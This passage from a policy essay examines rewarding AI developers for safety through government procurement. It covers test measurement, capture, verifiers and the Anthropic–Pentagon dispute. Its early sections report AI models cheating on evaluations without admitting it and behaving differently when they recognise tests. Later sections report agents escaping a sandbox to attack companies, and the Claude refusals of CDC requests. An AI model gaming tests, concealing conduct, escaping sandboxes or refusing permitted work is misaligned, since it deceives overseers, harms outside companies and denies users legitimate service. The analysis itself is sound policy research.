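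Asking the models what they had done was not a reliable way to detect cheating. They often didn't admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating, and its staff read the transcripts before publishing any capability results.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI thinks this is because cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. If so, a cheating test could distinguish developers by something they control, which many benchmarks can't do. But AISI's monitor misses some attempts, so its figures are minimums, and a model that hid its cheating well would look better than one that cheated openly.

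A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so someone who counted only disclosures would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

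AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. It may also suspect a test during ordinary work and behave the same way there. The danger is a difference between the two settings, which could reverse a ranking of developers. Suppose one developer's model breaks the rules in 1% of tasks, whether or not it suspects a test. A rival's model breaks them in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of those where it suspects a test. If the rival's model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and never in real use, its measured rate is

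0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.3%

The rival would look more than three times as safe, although its model breaks the rules five times as often in real use. A large reward for good test results would make test results more misleading if it led developers to train their models in ways that happened to make the models better at detecting tests.

Tests of what a model can do suffer less from this problem than tests of how it chooses to behave. If a model completes a difficult attack without cheating, it has the ability, even if it suspected it was being tested. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model might have held back or the tester might have missed a better way to prompt it. Government tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, but a reward for safety depends on showing that it is safe.

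Public testers also have limited capacity. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents in one of them took action against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. A developer whose contract depended on the paused tests would have had to wait. The White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but prevents agencies and losing bidders from judging what a pass means.

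### Counting incidents

Incident records show what happened in real use, so a model can't improve them by behaving well only in tests. They can also reveal failures inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott and colleagues report that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from such environments.

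A count of incidents depends on how hard a developer looks for them. Suppose one developer's models cause 10 serious incidents in a year and it detects 8, while another's cause 30 and it detects 6. The second developer would appear safer. A reward for low numbers would discourage it from improving its monitoring, much as OSHA's programme gave employers a reason to record fewer injuries. A popular model will also have more incidents than one that few people use, even if each use is equally risky.

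American incident records are still too sparse to compare developers. The federal AI task force did not assign an official to set up ways to report incidents until October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). California already requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but in September the governor asked officials whether the definition should cover more cases in which developers lose control of their systems.

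A government could reward developers for reporting incidents promptly and completely, rather than for reporting few of them. A developer would lose the reward if investigators later found an incident it had hidden. This would work only if someone outside the company had a reasonable chance of discovering hidden incidents.

### When a reward draws effort away from unmeasured work

All of these measures leave out part of what makes a developer safe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if an employer values several tasks but can measure only some, and the tasks compete for the worker's time, a strong reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples was a teacher paid by test results, who has less reason to encourage curiosity. The employer may do better with a weak reward or only a fixed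 wage.

Suppose a developer has ten safety teams. It can assign them to tests that count towards a government safety score, or to investigations of strange behaviour that don't count. For each kind of work, the first team is worth $10 million to the developer, the second $9 million, and so on, so the developer assigns five teams to each. Each team also cuts expected harm to the public by twice what it is worth to the developer.

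The government then pays $4 million for every team that works on the scored tests. A sixth team on the tests is now worth $9 million to the developer, compared with $6 million on investigations. A seventh is worth $8 million, compared with $7 million. An eighth would be worth $7 million on the tests but $8 million on investigations, so the developer stops at seven.

| | Teams on scored tests | Teams on investigations | Expected public harm falls by |
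|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 5 | 5 | $160 million |
| $4 million for each team on scored tests | 7 | 3 | $152 million |

The government has paid $28 million for a better score and $8 million less protection.

This happens because the number of teams is fixed. If the developer could hire as many teams as it wanted for $5.5 million each, it would still put five on tests and five on investigations without the reward. With the reward, it would put nine on tests and keep five on investigations, and expected harm would fall by $188 million. The reward can also help unmeasured work if the two kinds of work support each other, for instance if tests reveal behaviour worth investigating. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a large reward introduced quickly would probably move people between tasks before it brought in new researchers.

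A government could reduce developers' incentive to neglect unscored work by tying less money to the score. It could also choose which projects to examine after the developer has done them, instead of publishing a list in advance, so that any project might count.

### Who would check the checkers?

Choosing projects after the fact requires someone who can see how the company works internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, but the argument doesn't depend on who does it, because a test of the finished model can't show whether the company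 monitored earlier versions.

Independent verifiers could do these inspections if buyers could tell good verifiers from bad ones. Cities rely on accredited laboratories and certificates for goods such as water treatment chemicals, but in 2025 Royall found no equivalent for AI. In September 2026, California passed a law to create one.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the full text of the law, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 2028, the criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The governor's order brought that deadline forward by eight months. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain the tests and methods they would use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending verifiers, taking into account false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Once designated, verifiers must report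 each year on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version, as summarised by CalMatters, stops them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

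Under SB 813, the company under assessment may pay the verifier at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else after a harsh report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. California could adopt the same arrangement for AI, though with only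 a few qualified verifiers, random assignment would make it harder to avoid one with a conflict of interest.

Verifiers can depend on developers for free access to models as well as for fees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but a public fund for verifiers' computing costs would remove one reason to doubt them.

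Hiring a verifier is also voluntary under California's law, and the state doesn't endorse any model. If a developer is sued over harm, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives a careful developer some reason to hire a verifier, while a careless one can avoid the risk of a bad report by not hiring one. Once several leading developers have reports, however, buyers may become suspicious of a developer without one.

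The law doesn't give agencies a ready-made score. A California Assembly committee said the verifiers in an earlier draft could judge whether a system went beyond minimum compliance, which officials need to know to award extra points. The law as passed calls for expertise in assessing risks but doesn't mention judging whether a system exceeds the minimum. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the companies being assessed will help write the standards.

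### What a government can reward now

Agencies can already reward qualities they can test in the product they are buying. A tax agency, for example, could try to make each bidder's assistant reveal another taxpayer's records, using attacks the bidders haven't seen, and give more points to the assistants that resist more attacks.

Governments can also reward developers for making themselves easier to inspect. Officials can confirm that a developer gave testers access by an agreed date, published the results and reported known incidents on time. An inspector can check details of a developer's security, such as whether one employee could copy a model without anyone else's approval. These checks would give the government better evidence than it has now, though they don't show that the model is safe. A dishonest developer would also find this evidence harder to fake than a statement of principles.

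These conditions work better as fixed minimums than as a ranking, because governments can tell from the evidence whether a developer allows outside testing, but not which of the two safest developers is safer. Large payments for low incident counts or high benchmark scores would be a mistake while developers can improve those figures without reducing the danger.

Nobody can yet reliably reward developers for being less likely to cause a catastrophe, or for building models that won't deceive their operators. Passing a test is weak evidence of either when the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The tax agency could therefore require bidders to give testers access and report incidents promptly. It could also award points for models that resist the agency's own attacks, but it should award none for a bidder's assurance that its model would never deceive anyone.

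## Would rewards entrench large firms or be captured by them?

Someone has to interpret the tax agency's conditions by deciding how much access testers need, which incidents a developer must report and which attacks an assistant should resist. A developer that helps make these decisions could shape the conditions to suit itself.

### The theory of capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. He expected an industry to prefer barriers against new competitors over money from the state. Limits on oil imports, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every company that entered the business.

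Cash subsidies are more attractive to established firms when newcomers can't easily enter the industry. Frontier AI is such an industry, so established developers could expect to keep most of a safety subsidy. An expensive eligibility condition would also help them by keeping smaller rivals out of public contracts.

But small firms don't always lose. Under the oil limits, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Stigler thought this was because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

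*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theory that followed. One kind of model has a legislature, an agency and a company that knows more about its own costs than either of them. The agency discovers part of what the company knows, and the company gains if the agency doesn't tell the legislature. In a subsidy scheme, an official might discover that a developer would have done its safety research without the subsidy. The developer keeps the money only if the official doesn't report this, and the prospect of a well-paid job could discourage the official from doing so.

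Capture can also be partial. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a book on how to prevent it, reject the older view that powerful companies inevitably get the regulation they want. A government can therefore reasonably ask how exposed a particular scheme is to capture, and which changes would reduce that exposure.

### When a rule favours a firm because it is safer

A rule can help one developer without being captured. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. If a safer developer wins more contracts because agencies value safety, the policy does not meet the condition of harming the public interest, even if the developer lobbied for it.

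A condition that only one developer meets may favour it for being secure or for being rich. Suppose an agency requires that no employee can copy a model without a colleague's approval, and only one developer qualifies. Its rivals can qualify by changing their procedures, which also makes their models harder to steal. Now suppose the agency instead requires developers to own their data centres, and again only that developer qualifies. A rival that rents from a well-guarded cloud company may be just as secure, but it would have to spend billions of dollars to qualify.

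The weights given to each criterion are harder to judge. A developer with excellent security and mediocre testing could sincerely argue that security should count for most of the safety score. If officials agreed, the result would be tilted in that developer's favour even though every criterion was sound. Officials can guard against this by setting the weights before they know how each company would score.

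### How AI companies influence policy

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society. None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The forms of industry influence they mentioned most often were agenda-setting (15 interviews), direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors, and most did not think US policy was already captured.

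These interviews show what well-informed people suspected, not what companies achieved. One expert wasn't worried about barriers to competition because AI developers had not yet succeeded in selling their products, which is no longer the case. Another argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a good point about frontier developers, but it doesn't apply to the smaller companies that adapt models and sell applications to public bodies.

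Companies can influence a reward scheme in several ways, including through their expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Evidence from public comments is less worrying. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals related to AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society supplied more research and legal sources.

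Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But companies can speak to officials privately, and the experts in the 2024 interviews described dinners and closed meetings. Supplying evidence is also different from having influence. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on federal rules in general, which found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on the final text.

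Companies can also help draft the criteria. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into regulation, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. Rewards are especially vulnerable to this because officials looking for good practice will naturally start with what the leading developers already do. In Europe, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on industry-led standards and leaves developers considerable discretion in how they comply. An agency that gave points for meeting such a standard would adopt any bias in it.

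Money can influence the people who check developers and those who write the criteria. Academic reviewers may depend on developers for research funding or computing power, and verifiers may depend on them for fees. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls the norms for disclosing such funding lenient. A government could at least require everyone who designs or scores a safety reward to declare these ties publicly.

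Officials may also hope to work for the companies they assess. The experts interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how much this mattered at the time, but some expected it to matter more once AI rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. Even an official who never changes jobs can come to see things as the industry does. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and concluded that capture in established democracies usually has less to do with bribery than with subtle social processes such as closeness to the industry. A waiting period before officials can join a developer would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

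Once a subsidy exists, its recipients have a strong reason to defend it. If five developers each received $35 million a year, the $175 million total would cost each of about 150 million US taxpayers little more than a dollar. A developer would spend $1 million on lobbyists to keep its share, but hardly any taxpayer would lose enough money to bother opposing it. Industry already hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues.

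Press coverage suggests that companies have mostly used their influence to resist regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 examples of capture tactics in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common were arguments that regulation is excessive or stifles innovation, followed by violations and contentious readings of existing law. The figures reflect what journalists reported around these four events, so they can't establish which tactics worked. But they fit the experts' fear of weak rules and suggest companies would press for safety criteria that are easy to meet.

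### The accusation against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture in AI came in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also said the company was principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

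Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily follow but startups and open-source projects cannot. That month Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to comments by the investor Gavin Baker on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, writing that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. In the argument that followed, Sacks wrote that a federal AI regulator would create a queue of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China.

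In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) covers the exchange and largely sides with Amodei. Large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, which already has only a handful of competitors.

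California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act exempt smaller companies by applying only to those with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to an analysis in Lawfare, which adds that startups dispute how well this protects them. One reason for doubt is that a startup that builds on a large developer's model may pay part of the developer's compliance costs through higher prices.

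Some of Anthropic's critics also want regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. On this view, Anthropic can be sincere and still be the wrong company to write the rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a more general problem, in which sincere campaigners persuade lawmakers that a danger is serious and industry lobbyists then shape the resulting law to suit themselves.

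Anthropic's accusers can also have interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that would benefit from weaker rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but notes that, in recent decades, technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. That record makes Sacks's account less likely in general, but it is weak evidence about any one company's conduct.

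Better evidence would come from comparing what Anthropic tells officials in private with what it says in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. If governments published the drafts and amendments that each developer sent them, outsiders could see whether Anthropic defended the exemptions for small companies or tried to narrow them.

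Anthropic's response to criteria on which it would do badly would also help show its motives. Unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos, so a safety score that deducted points for past security failures would hurt the company. If Anthropic supported such a score, its support would be hard to explain as self-interest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a plan for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary adoption of measures it wants Congress to require. This adoption is consistent with either motive, because a company would adopt a measure early if it believed in it or if it wanted to turn its own practices into law.

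The dispute so far has been about rules, but Anthropic would have a more direct interest in a reward. It came first in the Future of Life Institute's index, so a preference based on similar criteria would bring it contracts as well as burden its rivals. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. That objection is stronger against a subsidy than against a law that costs every large developer money.

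### Small developers and open-weight models

Even a well-meant safety condition can favour large companies, because much of the cost of meeting it is fixed. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Established drug companies can afford the trials required by US regulators much more easily than small innovators can. Many smaller banks closed or sold up after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 raised their administrative costs. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

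Suppose an AI supplier must spend $5 million a year on evaluations, audits and paperwork to qualify for a safety preference. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 25% for one with $20 million. If the smaller company makes a 30% profit on public contracts, it needs almost $17 million of extra sales to recover the cost. The median state AI contract is worth about $1 million, so the company would need about 17 extra contracts of that size.

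The cost depends largely on whether the company can use the same evidence everywhere. If ten states accept one evaluation, the cost stays at $5 million. If each state demands its own evaluation, a small supplier would probably give up on most states, while a large one could hire staff to handle them. Governments could also pay for the tests, or let a startup that uses another developer's model rely on that developer's results and test only what it has added.

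Exempting small companies from a rule saves them the cost of compliance, but exemptions work less well for rewards. A startup exempt from testing under a certification scheme has no certificate, so it misses out on the reward, and customers may assume its products are less safe. It needs a cheaper way to qualify, such as a shorter test for lower-risk products.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can't withdraw it, monitor how they use it or restore safeguards they remove. The maker therefore can't meet some safety conditions.

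This question came up in the dispute over the GSA's draft AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia expected the draft to exclude open-weight developers from government work, because it could have placed duties on publishers with no connection to the government. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to taking responsibility for models it doesn't control. Both companies had commercial reasons to complain, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Palantir would have faced extra liability, but a duty can improve safety only if whoever it applies to is able to carry it out.

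The final clause's exemption for subcontractors that never handle government data should help publishers of open models. A safety preference could go further by assigning each duty to whoever controls that part of the system. The publisher would be responsible for testing the model before release, and the company that runs it for monitoring, access and security. The agency could then score the whole service. Some duties would be unnecessary when an agency runs its own copy of an open model. For example, the agency wouldn't need notice of changes from the supplier, because nobody can change that copy without the agency's permission.

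This approach would be fair to open models in contracts where the main risks come from the agency's own use. But someone else could still download the same model, strip out its safeguards and use it to plan an attack. If a government wants to reward protection against that kind of misuse, a closed model with good monitoring may deserve more points, and its advantage would reflect a real difference in safety. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, argued in a July letter that closed models are "not inherently safe" either, since they can suffer breaches and fail in ways outsiders can't see. The score should depend on evidence of good monitoring, because a developer can keep its model closed and still monitor it badly.

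Favouring open models can also be a form of capture. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act through a broad definition of its open-source exemption. Two other experts cited Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

### What it costs to favour some bidders

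California gives small businesses a 5% advantage when they bid for state-funded road contracts, but not for those with federal funding. Marion (2007), in *Are bid preferences benign?*, compared the two and found that the preference raised the government's costs by 3.8%. For each additional dollar that went to small businesses, the programme wasted about 27 cents.

Almost all of the efficiency loss came from large, efficient companies deciding not to bid. Marion estimates that if those companies had bid, the loss would have been about 0.1% of costs instead of 3.6%. A preference can save money if everyone still bids, because companies that don't receive it have to cut their prices to win.

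The same thing could happen with the tax agency's contract. Suppose Bidder A must spend $300,000 to prepare its bid and would make a $2 million profit if it won. With a 50% chance of winning, A can expect $1 million from bidding, so it will bid. If a safety preference cuts its chance to 10%, A can expect only $200,000, so it won't. Bidder B then faces less competition and can charge more. The agency's extra cost may therefore be much larger than the price difference between the two original bids.

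Later research on California found a smaller cost. *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions* (Krasnokutskaya and Seim, 2011) studied 697 projects from 2002 to 2005 and estimated that the preference changed total costs by no more than 1.5%. It changed the winner in only 5% of projects. Small businesses won 39% of the contracts but 15% of the money, below the state's goal of 25%. A preference large enough to reach that goal would have raised total costs by 1.4%, but by 3.2% for one common type of project.

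Preferences did better in Virginia, where agencies could favour small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses when they bought goods such as office paper and canned food. *Affirmative action as a cost cutting tool in procurement markets* (Mummalaneni, 2026) used bids from 2006 and 2007 to simulate different policies and found that larger preferences would have reduced spending, because they would have forced the cheapest suppliers to lower their prices. The savings would have been more than four times as large if agencies had varied the preference and not announced it in advance.

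A frontier AI contract is more like a contract for roads than one for canned food, because bids are expensive to prepare and there are few capable suppliers, so losing one bidder matters. On a $200 million contract, Marion's 3.8% cost increase would come to $7.6 million. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer can become safer to win a preference, while a large road builder can't become small. A developer that knows the criteria a year ahead has a reason to improve and bid, but one that first sees them in the tender may stay out.

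Virginia's secret discounts would be a poor model despite the savings. Developers wouldn't know how much safety was worth to the agency, so they couldn't decide how much to invest in it. If officials could set the preference after seeing the bids, they could also use it to choose the winner.

### Which safeguards would work

A government should start by opening the criteria to any firm, but formally open criteria can still exclude some firms in practice. Requirements that describe results, as the head restraint standard did, let firms use different methods. Where a government can reward only a practice, such as outside testing, it should also accept any alternative that a developer can show works as well.

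Publishing scores would make favouritism and capture easier to spot. If one company regularly did better on the parts that officials judged than on the parts that anyone could measure, outsiders would have reason to ask why. Agencies would need to keep the test questions and any dangerous findings secret, but they could publish the marks, the weights and the reasons for each decision. Publication would also make a good score more valuable, which would give companies more incentive to train their models for the test.

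Expiry dates alone are a weak safeguard against capture. Congress created the general research credit as a temporary measure in 1981, kept extending it and made it permanent in 2015. Each deadline gave recipients another chance to lobby. An expiry date would do more if lawmakers could renew the subsidy only after an independent body had published an estimate of how much additional safety work it had bought. The eligibility criteria should expire sooner than the subsidy, perhaps every year, since a test that separates good developers from bad ones today may be trivial for the next generation of models to pass.

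Paying verifiers from a common fund has the best evidence behind it, because auditors in the Gujarat experiment became more truthful when companies no longer chose and paid them. Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would keep developers from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. The proposal would fall short of the Gujarat arrangement if developers still paid their assigned evaluators directly.

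The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run evaluator could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private evaluators, because there are only about five frontier developers to assess. Public evaluators would not depend on developers' fees, though they might still want to work for those developers later. They would also answer to elected officials, which protects against commercial pressure but creates political pressure.

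Using several suppliers for each contract would keep competitors in the market and make it easier for an agency to drop a supplier, but it would also weaken the reward. In the earlier example, a 25-point better chance of winning a $200 million contract was worth $15 million to a developer. If four suppliers split the work equally, the same improvement in a developer's chance of getting a share would be worth $3.75 million. The agency could restore some of the incentive by moving work during the contract towards the suppliers that did best in its tests. All four shares could still go to large developers if small companies had no realistic chance of winning one, so the agency might reserve some of the simpler tasks for new suppliers.

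If companies can appeal, officials have to write down their reasons, and an excluded company has a way to expose a biased criterion. But large companies can afford more lawyers, and the model at issue can be obsolete before a long appeal ends. A quick, cheap review by a technical panel would help a small developer more than a year-long court appeal.

Appeals also don't fix criteria that are too weak. Only actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest can challenge a US federal award through the usual bid protest process, and a company that qualified easily has no reason to complain that the test was too easy. Yet most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared weak requirements. Their recommendations include more technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent funding for the AI field. In a reward scheme, a government could give some of that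 money to researchers who aren't competing for contracts and ask them to show, before each renewal, how an unsafe developer could pass.

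## What happens when officials disagree about what counts as safe?

Keeping companies from shaping the criteria doesn't help if officials disagree about what a safe model is. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent much of 2026 in such a dispute with Anthropic. The company thought two military uses of its model Claude would be unsafe, while the department thought it unsafe to rely on a supplier that set limits on such uses.

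### From contract to exclusion

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out most of the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified work. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

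| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon gives Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
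| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures before her court |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
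| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

A supply-chain risk designation excludes a supplier's products from government systems on security grounds. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the designation more typically applies to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

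In its October petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive.

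### Why the Pentagon objected

A commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that the system will work when it is used. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted this concern, citing the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The Pentagon had some evidence that a supplier's limits can obstruct government work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Such calls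 would be hard to make during a battle.

The Pentagon also objected to a company deciding what the military may do. Voters can remove the officials who direct the armed forces, but not Anthropic's managers. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

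Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. These were mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, Anthropic's limits would have prevented little that the Pentagon planned to do, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

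### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and use a model to combine them with public posts to track millions of people. If the law allows that, Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal would not rule it out.

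Anthropic could not enforce its limits by technical means. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see what the military asks Claude, and cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. In court, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use and argued instead that it might hide something in a future version. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

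Anthropic says the government punished it for its views, and officials' words support this. The four-page memo justifying the designation complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and promised a "more patriotic service", while Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He probably would not have written that to a company he believed might sabotage the military's systems.

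### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled on section 3252, a 2010 law that covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise undermine it. She concluded that the law is aimed at covert acts, so it doesn't apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had not properly considered less drastic measures, and that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and to a hearing.

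The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. In an opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the person needs no bad motive and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever.

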